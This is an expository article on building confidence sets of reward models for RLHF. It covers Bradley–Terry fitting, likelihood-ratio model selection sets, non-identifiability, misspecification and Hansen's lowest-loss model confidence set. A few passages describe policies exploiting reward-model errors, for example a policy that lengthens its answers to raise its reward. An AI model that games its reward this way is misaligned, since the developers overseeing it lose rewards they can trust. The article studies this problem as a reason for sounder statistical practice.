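# Confidence sets of reward models: what they would report and whether their coverage survives reward ambiguity

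## Reward models, preference data and the idea of a confidence set

A confidence set of reward models is a set built to contain the true reward model with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. Statisticians first developed such sets for ordinary regression, where several models often explain the same data about equally well and choosing one of them is close to random. AI developers face the same problem when they train language models on human judgements. They use the judgements to fit a reward model, which gives each response a number (higher means better), and then train the language model to score well on it. Many different reward models can fit the same judgements, but developers normally report and use only one.

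### How developers fit and use a reward model

In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer writes the reward by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic, and lists agents that collected a hand-written reward through loopholes without doing the task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead infers the reward from people's judgements. Most versions first learn a reward function, which is any rule that gives a number to each response to a prompt, and then train a policy on it. The policy is the AI system under training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Because the two steps are separate, developers can inspect the reward model before they train anything on it, and it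 makes sense to ask for several reward models instead of one.

The standard recipe for training a reward model comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The reward data covered some 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Records of which of two responses a person preferred are called preference data. These data were noisy, and two labelers agreed only about 73% of the time. OpenAI then took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and a response.

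To get from such records to a reward, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 to measure playing strength and which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depend only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

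Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reward function and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting then means choosing the $r$ that makes the observed preferences most probable, which is to say the $r$ with the highest log-likelihood over the $n$ recorded pairs:

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big),$$

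with $y_i^{+}$ the preferred response and $y_i^{-}$ the other one. A reward function that rates all responses alike earns $\log \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$ per pair. One that puts the preferred response ahead by 2 earns about $-0.13$.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out a special case that matters a great deal for the statistics. Suppose the reward is linear in some features of the response, $r(x,y) = \eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $\eta$ their weights. The difference in rewards is then

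$$\eta^{\top}\big[\phi(x,y^{+}) - \phi(x,y^{-})\big],$$

and the whole exercise becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are feature differences. Take two features, length in hundreds of words and number of factual errors, with weights 0.2 and −1. A response that is 200 words longer than its rival and has one error fewer leads by $0.4 + 1 = 1.4$, and the model predicts that people prefer it 80% of the time. Logistic regression is old and well-understood territory, with a full theory of tests and intervals. In practice the features are the internal activations of a language model (4,096 numbers per response for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA) and developers usually train those activations along with the weights. The theory for fixed features then no longer applies as it stands.

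Policy training uses the fitted reward in place of the people. The developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift and $\tau$ sets its price. The penalty is there because the reward model has errors, and an optimiser tends to find them.

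Reward-model training has grown in scale since InstructGPT, but it still uses the same formula. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry objective alone. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used one of these models in an eight-stage training pipeline. Mathematics and code come early, with rewards that a program can check, and the learned reward model comes last because it is the easiest reward to game. Training with it raised the language model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. On one set of harder prompts, however, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

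### From a confidence interval to a list of models

Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 60 prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best estimate of the reward difference is $\log(60/40) \approx 0.41$, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0 to about 0.81. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if we repeatedly collected new sets of 100 judgements and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true difference. The long-run share that actually contain it is the interval's coverage, and the stated 95% is its nominal level. Coverage can differ from the nominal level, and someone with a single dataset has no direct way to notice.

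Zheng, Ferrari and Yang extend the idea from numbers to models in *Model Selection Confidence Sets by Likelihood Ratio Testing*. They object that ordinary model selection, when data are noisy, picks more or less at random from a large group of equivalent candidates and discards the rest, including some that may be scientifically valid explanations. A "model" here is a choice of which parameters may differ from zero. For the reward with two features, there are four models: length and errors both matter, only length matters, only errors matter, or neither does. With $p$ features there are up to $2^p$. Coverage now means the probability, over repeated datasets, that the confidence set contains the true model.

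A list needs a rule for striking candidates off, and the likelihood ratio statistic supplies one. Fit the full model, the largest under consideration, and then the smaller candidate, and double the gap in log-likelihood:

$$\Lambda = 2\big\{\ell(\text{full model}) - \ell(\text{smaller model})\big\} \;\xrightarrow{\;d\;}\; \chi^2_d \quad \text{if the smaller model is true.}$$

The full model always fits at least as well, since it has more freedom. Wilks' theorem describes how much better it fits by luck in large samples. When the $d$ extra parameters are superfluous, $\Lambda$ behaves like a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is the sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal draws. Each superfluous parameter therefore adds about 1 to $\Lambda$ on average. In 95% of datasets, $\Lambda$ stays below 3.84 for one extra parameter, 5.99 for two and 7.81 for three. These thresholds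 do not depend on the true weights.

In the example, the full model has one free parameter (the reward difference), and the smaller model sets it to zero. If 60 preferences out of 100 favor one response, $\Lambda \approx 4.03$ and the test rejects the smaller model. If 59 do, $\Lambda \approx 3.26$ and the test does not reject it. A likelihood-ratio set contains every smaller model that the test does not reject. By construction, the test keeps a true smaller model about 95% of the time, so the set contains it about that often.

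Most of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet in reward modelling. The number of parameters has to stay fixed as the data grow, the full model has to contain the process that produced the data, and every parameter has to affect the probabilities. The basic version also assumes independent observations. The InstructGPT paper reports that comparisons drawn from one ranking are so correlated that shuffling them into the dataset as separate items made the reward model overfit in a single pass. An analyst who treated the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses as independent would overstate the evidence and probably reject true models too often.

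### Three reasons why many rewards fit the same data

A confidence set may contain many reward models simply because data are scarce. With 240 preferences out of 400 instead of 60 out of 100, the interval for the reward difference would be half as wide. The choice of pairs also matters. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) attribute the speed of learning to the size of the reward margins and how well the comparisons connect the responses with one another. In the logistic regression, a pair that splits people evenly carries about five times as much information as a pair with the same feature difference on which 95% of people agree. Confidence sets are designed to handle scarce data. They shrink as data accumulate and, for a fixed number of parameters and a large enough sample, keep their nominal coverage.

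Suppose every pair in the dataset consists of two responses of equal length. The feature difference for length is then always zero, so the weight on length drops out of the likelihood, and a million more such pairs would not constrain it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, and this weight is not identifiable. Every Bradley–Terry model has some ambiguity of this sort, because only differences in reward enter the formula. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that rewards are therefore identifiable only up to an added constant, and that a global ranking requires a chain of comparisons linking all the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about RLHF, that learned rewards are comparable only between responses or features connected by similar training comparisons.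 Chang and colleagues report that the Skywork model gave the preferred responses in one dataset an average score of 17.06 and those in another −4.23. They warn against ranking the datasets by these figures, because the scores have no common zero point.

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt is harmless, because the constant also cancels when the policy chooses among them. The free weight on length does matter, because a policy can write longer responses than those in the data, and the data do not determine the reward for doing so. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not fix this, though different kinds of pairs might. A guarantee that the true reward is in the set with probability 95% also presumes that the data could in principle single out that reward. If they could not, either the set has to keep every reward that agrees with the true one on the support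 (the prompts and response pairs that the preference data can contain), or the guarantee has to be about something less than the reward itself.

The remaining reason is a wrong model of how people choose. A model family is misspecified when it does not contain the process that produced the data. The Bradley–Terry model forces preferences into a single ranking, so it cannot represent a group of people who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fang and colleagues note that the preference probabilities among $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ free values, while the Bradley–Terry model allows only $n-1$. For ten responses to a prompt, the model has nine free values to match 45 probabilities. A misspecified model can be fitted without any visible failure. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit converges to the member of the family closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the true preference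 probabilities on the pairs that people compared.

The reward function that best fits the preference data can still be a bad one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who attend unevenly to the differences between two responses, and shows that the fitted reward can then reverse the ranking they would give after deliberation. Summing the log odds of preference around a loop of responses detects part of this problem, because no reward function can reproduce the log odds if the total is not zero. But a habitual taste for concise answers or familiar formats leaves the total at zero. The Bradley–Terry model fits the resulting preferences, and its ranking is still wrong wherever habit outweighs the difference in quality that people noticed.

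On the mathematics alone, I think misspecification is the worst of the three for a confidence set, because more data make the problem worse.

The confidence set shrinks as usual, but around the closest Bradley–Terry reward, and its coverage of the reward that people would endorse can fall towards zero while the nominal level remains 95%.

### What a single reported model hides

A developer who reports only one reward model leaves all of this out. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". In the team's own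 controlled training runs, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed with more data, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, so the cause seems to be a shortage of data. But a gap between either of them and models based on Alibaba's Qwen remained after 100,000 pairs. That could mean that there was still too little data, or that ordinary preference pairs provide little information about such one-word questions. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

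Reward models also disagree when they are built on the same language model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on an ensemble of ten reward models, each a final layer trained independently on the same preferences over one frozen language model. Their scores for the same responses had variances ranging from 3 to 14. A variance of 4 means a typical deviation of 2, and a 2-point lead raises the predicted preference for a response from 50% to 88%. Some of this spread may not be real disagreement, because adding a constant to all of a layer's scores changes the raw scores but not which responses it prefers.

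A reward model's accuracy on one test does not show how reliable it will be elsewhere. The Skywork paper by Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, the usual benchmark, brought no consistent gain on seven newer ones. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a reason to expect errors even from a model that predicts held-out preferences well, because policy training favours responses that the reward model scores too highly, and those may be rare or absent in the preference data.

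Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a confidence set would serve better. Theorems give coverage under stated assumptions, mostly for statistical models in general. Some algorithms train a policy against a set of rewards, and a few have a coverage guarantee, such as *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), whose guarantee for relative rewards depends on a correct model of the feedback. Simulations can count how often a set contains the truth, because the experimenter chose it. Retraining experiments use real reward models, but nobody knows the true reward, so they can measure disagreement but not coverage. Nobody seems to have applied the likelihood ratio construction to a language-model reward model yet, so applying the theorems to such models is an inference.

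## Theory: testing smaller reward models against a full one

The likelihood-ratio set grew out of a method for linear regression. Ferrari and Yang (2015), in *Confidence Sets for Model Selection by F-Testing*, tested subsets of the predictors against the full list and kept those that an F-test did not reject. Zheng and colleagues replaced the F-test with a likelihood ratio test, which extends the method to logistic regression and many other models. These include Bradley–Terry reward models that are linear in fixed features, if the theory's assumptions hold. The theory does not strictly apply to reward models whose features are also trained, so for them it is only a guide.

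### The rejection rule and its coverage

Let the full model have $p$ free weights, and let a candidate $m$ keep $p_m$ of them and set the others to zero. The analyst computes $\Lambda_m$, the likelihood ratio statistic for $m$ against the full model, and keeps $m$ if $\Lambda_m \le q(\alpha;\, p - p_m)$. Here $q(\alpha; d)$ is the value that a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For a 95% set, $\alpha = 0.05$. The full model is in the set by default.

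A candidate fixes only which weights are zero, so "correctness and length matter" includes every reward that combines those two features. A candidate with unneeded features also counts as correct in the test, because it can reproduce the true reward by giving those features zero weight.

The true model $m^*$ consists of the features whose true weights are not zero. The set misses $m^*$ only if the test rejects it. In a large sample the log-likelihood is close to a quadratic function near its peak. $\Lambda_{m^*}$ is then roughly the squared length of a vector of standard normal noise in the $p - p_{m^*}$ directions that the smaller model rules out, hence the chi-square distribution. So for fixed $p$, as the number of comparisons grows,

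$$P(m^* \text{ is in the set}) = P\{\Lambda_{m^*} \le q(\alpha;\, p - p_{m^*})\} \to 1-\alpha.$$

The procedure runs up to $2^p$ tests but needs no correction for multiple testing, because only one of those tests can make the set miss the true model. The others determine how long the list is. If every weight in the full model is non-zero, $m^*$ is the full model and coverage is 100% by construction.

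*Model Class Selection* (2025) notes that in linear regression with Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio test is equivalent to an F-test and gives exact coverage even in small samples. Preferences are binary, so a reward model has to rely on the large-sample approximation.

### An example with three features

This example uses invented numbers. An analyst has 1,000 comparisons and has scored every response for correctness (C), length (L) and politeness (P). The analyst fits all eight models.

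| Model | Log-likelihood | $\Lambda$ | 95% threshold | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, L and P (full) | −620.0 | 0 | none | yes |
| C and L | −620.8 | 1.6 | 3.84 | yes |
| C and P | −621.3 | 2.6 | 3.84 | yes |
| L and P | −631.0 | 22.0 | 3.84 | no |
| C | −624.5 | 9.0 | 5.99 | no |
| L | −633.0 | 26.0 | 5.99 | no |
| P | −634.0 | 28.0 | 5.99 | no |
| none | −693.1 | 146.2 | 7.81 | no |

Three models remain after testing. All of them include correctness, but the data do not show whether length, politeness or both should be added. One of the three, CL, rewards correctness and length, and another, CP, rewards correctness and politeness. A developer who wanted a single model would probably report CL, which scores best here on both of the usual selection criteria, AIC and BIC. A policy trained on CL could increase its reward by lengthening its answers. Under CP, which fits the data almost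 as well, the extra length would not increase the reward.

A pattern like this arises when two features are correlated in the data, so that either can replace the other. Lewis and Battey (2023), in *Cox reduction and confidence sets of models*, simulated an extreme case with 100 observations of 25 variables. The first three variables were almost copies of one another (correlations of 0.99), and only the first two affected the outcome. The lasso, a popular method that returns one model, selected the second variable alone. Among the subsets of the first three variables, likelihood ratio tests at the 1% level kept four: {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The predictions of these four models had correlations of at least 0.97 with those of the full model, so the choice among them hardly matters for predicting similar data.

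It matters more for a reward model, because policy training changes the responses. If long answers in the preference data are usually polite, CL and CP will agree on most of them. But a policy can produce long, curt answers, and the two rewards disagree on those.

The conclusion also depends on the confidence level. At 99% the thresholds rise to 6.63, 9.21 and 11.34, and C alone, with $\Lambda = 9.0$, enters the set. The larger set has a stronger coverage guarantee, but the analyst can no longer conclude that people respond to anything besides correctness.

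### When every surviving model contains the true features

A procedure can get 100% coverage by always returning all $2^p$ models, but that set would be uninformative. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask when every model in the set contains all the true features, so that a model can be wrong only by including superfluous ones. They call this detectability.

It depends on how much signal a candidate leaves out. Write $\theta^*$ for the true weights, $\theta^*_m$ for the closest weights that candidate $m$ allows, and $F$ for the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the full dataset pins down the weights. The omitted signal is

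$$\delta_m = (\theta^*_m - \theta^*)^{\top} F(\theta^*)\,(\theta^*_m - \theta^*).$$

If $m$ includes every feature that matters, $\Lambda_m$ averages about $d = p - p_m$. If it omits one, the average rises to about $d + \delta_m$, and the test is more likely to reject $m$. $F$ grows in proportion to the number of observations, so $\delta_m$ does too. In the simplest case, each of $p$ unknown means is measured $n$ times with unit noise, and $\delta_m$ is $n$ times the sum of the squared means that $m$ wrongly sets to zero.

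Detectability holds if every candidate that omits a true feature has

$$\delta_m > B\, d \log(p/d)$$

for a large enough constant $B$, provided that the chi-square approximation is very accurate (its error has to shrink exponentially in the same quantity). The theorem does not give $B$ a value. The right-hand side comes from counting. Many candidates leave out $d$ features, and the logarithm of their number is of order $d\log(p/d)$ when $d$ is at most about half of $p$. The test has to reject every one of them that lacks a true feature. Its chance of wrongly keeping any particular one falls exponentially with $\delta_m$, so $\delta_m$ has to outpace the logarithm of the count. With 100 features and 50 left out, $d\log(p/d)$ is about 35. In the example of unknown means, it is enough for every non-zero mean to exceed a constant times $\sqrt{p/n}$.

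Zheng and colleagues also show that, for linear regression, nobody can weaken this condition in general by more than a constant factor. Suppose that every surviving model contained all the true features. Whenever the set also contained the true model, the features common to all survivors would be exactly the true ones, so the analyst could identify the true model. But if the total signal is below a small multiple of $r \log(p/r)$, where $r$ is the number of true features, Fano's inequality implies that no method can identify the true model that reliably. This condition replaces a weaker one in Ferrari and Yang's paper, which required roughly the square root of this amount and was derived incorrectly.

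A weak true feature therefore makes the set larger and harder to interpret, but it does not by itself make the set exclude the true model.

### Reading a long list

Even with strong signals, the list is usually long. Every model that contains the true features passes its own test about 95% of the time, and there are $2^{p-p_{m^*}}$ such models, or 32,768 if 5 of 20 features matter. Ferrari and Yang describe their set as typically rather large unless there are few predictors.

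Zheng and colleagues summarise the list by inclusion importance, the share of surviving models that contain a given feature. In the invented example correctness scores 1, and length and politeness each score 2/3. The natural benchmark for an irrelevant feature is 1/2 and not 0, because half of all the models that contain the true features also contain any given irrelevant one. Under the detectability condition, the importance of a true feature tends to 1. For an irrelevant feature, the large-sample probability of exceeding the benchmark by more than $\Delta$ satisfies

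$$P\big(\text{importance} > \tfrac12 + \Delta\big) \le \frac{\alpha(1+2\Delta)}{4\Delta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 1/6$, the bound implies that an irrelevant feature should score above 2/3 at most 10% of the time. Length and politeness each score exactly 2/3, so they do not exceed this threshold. *Model selection confidence sets for time series models* (De Bortoli, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) rescales the measure so that 1/2 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, which would give both features a score of 1/3.

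Single-feature frequencies lose information here. If correctness were the only true feature, the set would normally contain C, CL, CP and the full model, and an unlucky rejection of C would leave exactly the three survivors in the table. The same three could survive if people do care about length and politeness is merely correlated with it. In both cases, correctness scores 1, and length and politeness each score 2/3. According to the set, a model needs at least one of length and politeness, but this is visible only when pairs of features are examined.

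Ferrari and Yang's other remedy is to look at the lower boundary models, the survivors that contain no smaller survivor. In the example these are CL and CP, which show the choice between length and politeness. But the lower boundary models alone are not a confidence set. Zheng, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking the importance of genetic factors by variable selection confidence sets*, simulated logistic data with five predictors, only the first three of which mattered. With uncorrelated predictors, the 90% set had four models, and the smallest was the true one. With predictors correlated at 0.75, it had nine, including the true model, but the lower boundary models were {1, 3} and {1, 4}. An analyst who reported only those two would have left out the true model and included a predictor with no effect.

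### Searching when there are too many models

An analyst can fit every subset of 20 features, about a million models. With 100 features there are more than $10^{30}$. Zheng and colleagues use an adaptive random search instead. It gives each feature an inclusion probability, initially 0.5, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw 300 models by including each feature with its current probability, and compute the p-value of each model's likelihood ratio test.
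2. Set a provisional significance level so that roughly the best-fitting quarter of the draws pass, but never higher than the target of 0.05.
3. Among the models that pass, count how often each feature appears, and move its inclusion probability a fifth of the way towards that frequency.

The provisional level is tiny at first because nearly all the draws fit badly, and it rises as the draws improve. The analyst stops soon after it reaches 0.05, because in further rounds the probabilities of irrelevant features drift to 0 or 1 by chance.

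In a logistic regression with 200 observations and 100 features, 5 of them true, the team stopped after 15 rounds and drew a million models. Of these, 80.5% belonged to the confidence set. When they instead included each feature with probability 0.5, almost none of the models belonged to it.

This is a good way to sample from the set, but the sample does not have the set's 95% coverage of the true model. In this simulation, $2^{95}$ models contain all five true features. The search includes each irrelevant feature with probability near one half, so a million draws would practically never include the exact true model. The draws can still be used to estimate inclusion importance.

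Checking one named model is far easier, since it takes a single test. Zheng and colleagues did this with data on 50 genetic markers in 356 women, 284 of whom had breast cancer. Stepwise selection by BIC had chosen 5 markers, and the lasso 21. The lasso's model passed with a p-value of 0.88. The BIC model's p-value was 0.09, so it belonged to the 95% set but not the 90% set, which suggests that it may omit something. But the lasso's selection was unstable. When the team simulated 500 new datasets from the fitted lasso model and ran the method again, the new selection differed from the original by about 15 markers on average. Testing a single model may be the most practical use of the theory for reward models, because a developer with a simple candidate reward could check whether the comparisons rule it out without listing every alternative.

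### Cox and Battey's proposal

David Cox remarked in 1968 that several small combinations of variables often fit the same data. Cox and Battey (2017), in *Large numbers of explanatory variables, a semi-descriptive analysis*, turned this into a procedure for genomics, where a study may have thousands of variables and only a hundred people. They recommend reporting all the simple models that fit essentially equally well, whereas the lasso returns one. Battey, García Rasines and Tang (2025), in *Post-reduction inference for confidence sets of models*, state that their definition of a confidence set is the same as Ferrari and Yang's.

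The main difference is that Cox and Battey cut the list of variables before the tests, because nobody can fit the full model when there are more variables than people. For 1,000 variables, they arrange the labels at random in a 10 × 10 × 10 cube and fit a regression to each line of ten, in all three directions. Each variable appears in 3 of the 300 regressions, alongside different variables each time, and is kept if it does well in at least two. Further rounds reduce the list to about 10 or 20. The analyst then looks for outliers, curved effects and interactions, and finally tests all small subsets against the model that contains everything retained.

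Their set also does not automatically include the largest model. Lewis and Battey point out that it can therefore be empty, if no small model fits as well as the large one. For a reward, an empty set would be useful because it would show that no short list of features accounts for the preferences as well as the long list does. However, because the set is restricted to small models, it cannot contain the true model if that model has more features than the analyst's limit, and the analyst cannot check the limit directly from the data.

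Cox and Battey's way of condensing a long list also suits the length-and-politeness problem better than single frequencies do. Battey and colleagues describe a dataset for which two variables appeared in 96% and 94% of the reported models. Of the models without the second variable, 78% had a particular third variable instead, and only 1% of all the models had neither the second nor the third, so these two variables are substitutes.

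Choosing the large model from the same data used for the tests invalidates the guarantee. Because the large model was picked for fitting these data well, the smaller models look worse by comparison and the test rejects too many. Battey and Cox (2018), in *Large numbers of explanatory variables*, measured this effect in simulations with 100 people and 1,000 variables. In their first setting, with tests at the 1% level, the set contained the true model 57% of the time when they used all the data for both steps, and 99% of the time when they chose the variables on 70 people and tested models on the other 30. Splitting the data also raised the average number of false models in the set from 6.8 to 15.7. Battey and Cox regarded these calculations as a guide to tuning an exploratory method, and did not claim that they justify attaching a stated confidence to a particular analysis.

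### The objection from weak effects

The coverage proof assumes that the true weights stay fixed as the sample grows. Leeb, Pötscher and Kivaranovic (2018), in *Discussion on "Model Confidence Bounds for Variable Selection"*, argue that guarantees of this kind can mislead badly. They were criticizing model confidence bounds, a related method that Ferrari had developed with Yang Li and others. The method resamples the data many times, runs a model selector on each resample, and reports a small and a large model with at least, say, 95% of the selected models between them. The true model is also supposed to lie between the two.

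Suppose the selector is consistent, meaning that for any fixed weights it finds the true model with probability tending to 1, and that it makes the same choice on the resamples. In the limit, the two bounds then coincide with the selector's choice. Now suppose a weight that was exactly zero becomes $c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size and $c$ a nonzero constant. This shift is about as large as the estimation error, so no test can reliably tell the old data from the new. With probability tending to 1, the selector still leaves out the feature, which now has an effect, so the reported model is wrong. The method's worst-case coverage therefore tends to zero, although its coverage tends to 100% for every fixed set of weights.

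Leeb and colleagues checked this with 300 observations, 15 predictors and 6 true effects. They set five effects to 1 and varied the sixth between 0.05 and 2. The nominal level was 90%, but the lowest coverage they found was 45% with BIC and 16% with SCAD. The lowest coverage was 92% with AIC and 94% with the lasso, both of which tend to keep extra variables. They caution that a wider search might have found lower coverage for those two.

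This argument mostly doesn't apply to the likelihood-ratio set, because the set uses no selector. Suppose the true reward depends on correctness and, weakly, on length. The test of CL then checks only whether politeness has zero weight. It does, however small the weight on length, so the test still keeps CL about 95% of the time. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the F-test keeps the true model with exactly the nominal probability for all weights and sample sizes, so worst-case coverage equals the nominal level. *On inferential equivalence classes of causal models* (Edgar and Battey, 2026) studies Gaussian causal models with effects that shrink at exactly the rate in the objection. The set still includes the true model with the nominal probability. Wrong models also stay in the set, some much longer than others, depending on how closely their predictions follow those of the true model.

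The objection does apply to shortcuts based on the set. Take 1,000 comparisons in which the two responses always differ by one unit of length, and let the true weight on length be 0.1, enough to move an even preference to 52.5%. The signal that C alone leaves out is at most about $1000 \times 0.1^2/4 = 2.5$, and the test rejects C in at most about 27% of datasets. In the other 73% or more, C stays in the set, so CL is not a lower boundary model. The full set therefore contains the true model, CL, about 95% of the time, while the list of lower boundary models contains it at most about 27% of the time. De Bortoli and colleagues cite a result that the lower boundary tends to consist of the true model alone with probability $1-\alpha$. That result assumes fixed weights, and Leeb and colleagues warn about results of this kind. Inclusion importance has the same weakness, though Zheng and colleagues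 do state how strong the effects must be.

A smaller gap remains for logistic regression. If weights can be arbitrarily large, some comparisons have nearly certain outcomes, the log-likelihood is no longer close to quadratic, and the chi-square threshold may be wrong at any given sample size. The fixed-weight theorem does not give a guarantee that holds for all weights at once, which would require a limit on their size and enough variation in the features. This problem arises with very strong preferences, not with the very weak effects that prompted the original objection.

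### What the method needs from a reward model

Each candidate must be nested in the full model, which means it can be obtained by restricting the full model's parameters. A reward based on Gemma and another based on Llama are not nested in each other, so the test cannot compare them unless someone builds a larger model that contains both. An ensemble of output layers on one frozen language model is also unsuitable, because its members are different estimates of the same weights, with no restrictions to zero to test. A developer could test a particular set of weights if they came from other data, but the result would be a region of weights, not a list of simpler explanations.

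Named features, such as the three in the example, fit the theory best. The activations of a frozen language model also give a family of nested candidates, but "activation 812 has no weight" would not be a useful explanation. Someone would first have to find directions in the activations that correspond to properties people recognise. There would also be thousands of weights, and the proof for fixed $p$ is of little help in that case.

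The full model must also include everything that people respond to, in the correct form, because the test compares each candidate with the full model and not with the people. Suppose that the labelers liked bullet points, that nobody measured them, and that long answers usually had more. The weight on length would absorb the effect, and CL could easily pass the test even if nobody cared about length. No model on the list would then be true, so a 95% chance of containing the true one would be meaningless. Zheng and colleagues say that their set is meaningful only under correct specification. Battey and colleagues propose tests that need no larger model for comparison. These tests hold fixed the statistics used to estimate a candidate and check whether the rest of the data look typical for it. Battey and colleagues work this out in detail for Gaussian linear regression and only sketch it for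 other models.

Fine-tuning creates the same difficulty as Cox and Battey's first stage. If a developer trains the features on the same comparisons that later test the smaller models, the full model has an unfair advantage. Battey and colleagues consider logistic regression the worst case. With many candidate variables, some small combination often predicts every outcome in the sample by chance. If that combination gets into the full model, the test rejects the true model unless the true model also predicts every outcome. The obvious remedy is to train the features on one part of the preference data and run the tests on another. Splitting the data this way is easier for developers with millions of comparisons than for geneticists with a hundred patients.

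Finally, the guarantee matters only if some true weights are exactly zero. That is plausible for a few well-chosen features but unlikely for thousands of activations, since nearly all of them probably have some slight relation to what people prefer. If no true weight is zero, the true model is the full model, which is in the set by default, so coverage is 100% whatever the data. A developer could still use the set to see which simpler rewards the comparisons cannot rule out.

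## Theory: keeping every model whose prediction loss may be the lowest

The likelihood-ratio set needs a full model that contains both the truth and every candidate. Nobody has such a model for two reward models built on different language models. Economists had a similar problem with inflation forecasts, which come from unrelated models that few people believe are exactly true. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, looked for the best model on a given list rather than the true one. Their lowest-loss set contains every listed model whose expected prediction loss may be the lowest. To build one for reward models, a developer needs only the models' predictions on comparisons not used in training.

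### How the procedure shortens the list

The analyst starts with a finite list of models and a loss, which is a number for how badly a model predicted one observation. For a reward model and a held-out pair, the loss could be 1 if the model prefers the response that the person rejected and 0 otherwise. It could also be the log loss, $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$. Let $\mu_{ij}$ be the expected loss of model $i$ minus that of model $j$. The target is

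$$M^* = \{\, i : \mu_{ij} \le 0 \text{ for every } j \text{ on the list} \,\},$$

which is one model, or several if they tie for the lowest expected loss. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Test whether all the models still on the list have the same expected loss.
2. If the test does not reject this, stop and report all of them.
3. If it does, remove the model with the worst record and return to step 1.

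Hansen and colleagues take each model's average loss minus the average across the remaining models, and divide the difference by its standard error. The test statistic is the largest of these ratios, and the model with that ratio is the one to remove. This maximum has no standard distribution, because it depends on how the models' losses are correlated. The analyst therefore approximates its distribution with a bootstrap, resampling the data many times, shifting the losses so that all the models have the same expected loss, and recording how large the maximum gets by chance.

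With the same level $\alpha$ in every test, the coverage statement is

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} P(M^* \subseteq \text{reported set}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The procedure needs no correction for repeated testing because it stops at the first test that does not reject. In a large sample, step 3 removes inferior models until only the best are left. The procedure then removes one of the best models only if the next test wrongly rejects, which has probability at most $\alpha$. If there is a single best model, it is the last one left and is never removed, so its coverage tends to 100% as the sample grows.

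Stopping at the first test that does not reject can change which models remain. In an example by Hansen and colleagues, the successive tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.04. At the 5% level, the procedure removes the first four models and stops at the fifth test. The sixth model also stays, because the procedure never reaches the test that would have removed it.

The length of the final list depends on how informative the data are. When Hansen and colleagues compared 19 forecasts of US consumer price inflation, the 75% set kept 7 of them for the volatile years from 1970 to 1983 and 18 for the quiet years from 1984 to 1996.

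The size of the set also depends on how similar the models' errors are. In one simulation with 10 models and 250 observations, the 90% set contained 6.5 models on average when the losses were independent, and 1.5 when they had a correlation of 0.95. The expected gaps between the losses were the same in both cases, but shared errors cancel when one loss is subtracted from another. This should make the set smaller for reward models trained on the same preferences, which probably share many of their mistakes.

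### The best model on the list may still be poor

Hansen and colleagues do not assume that any listed model is true, and their set gives no information about unlisted models. With log loss, a model's expected loss is the unavoidable noise in people's choices plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's. The target is therefore the listed model with the smallest divergence from the true probabilities, and it exists even if every listed model is wrong. Because a lowest-loss set only has to contain this model, it keeps its coverage under misspecification, which can ruin the coverage of a likelihood-ratio set.

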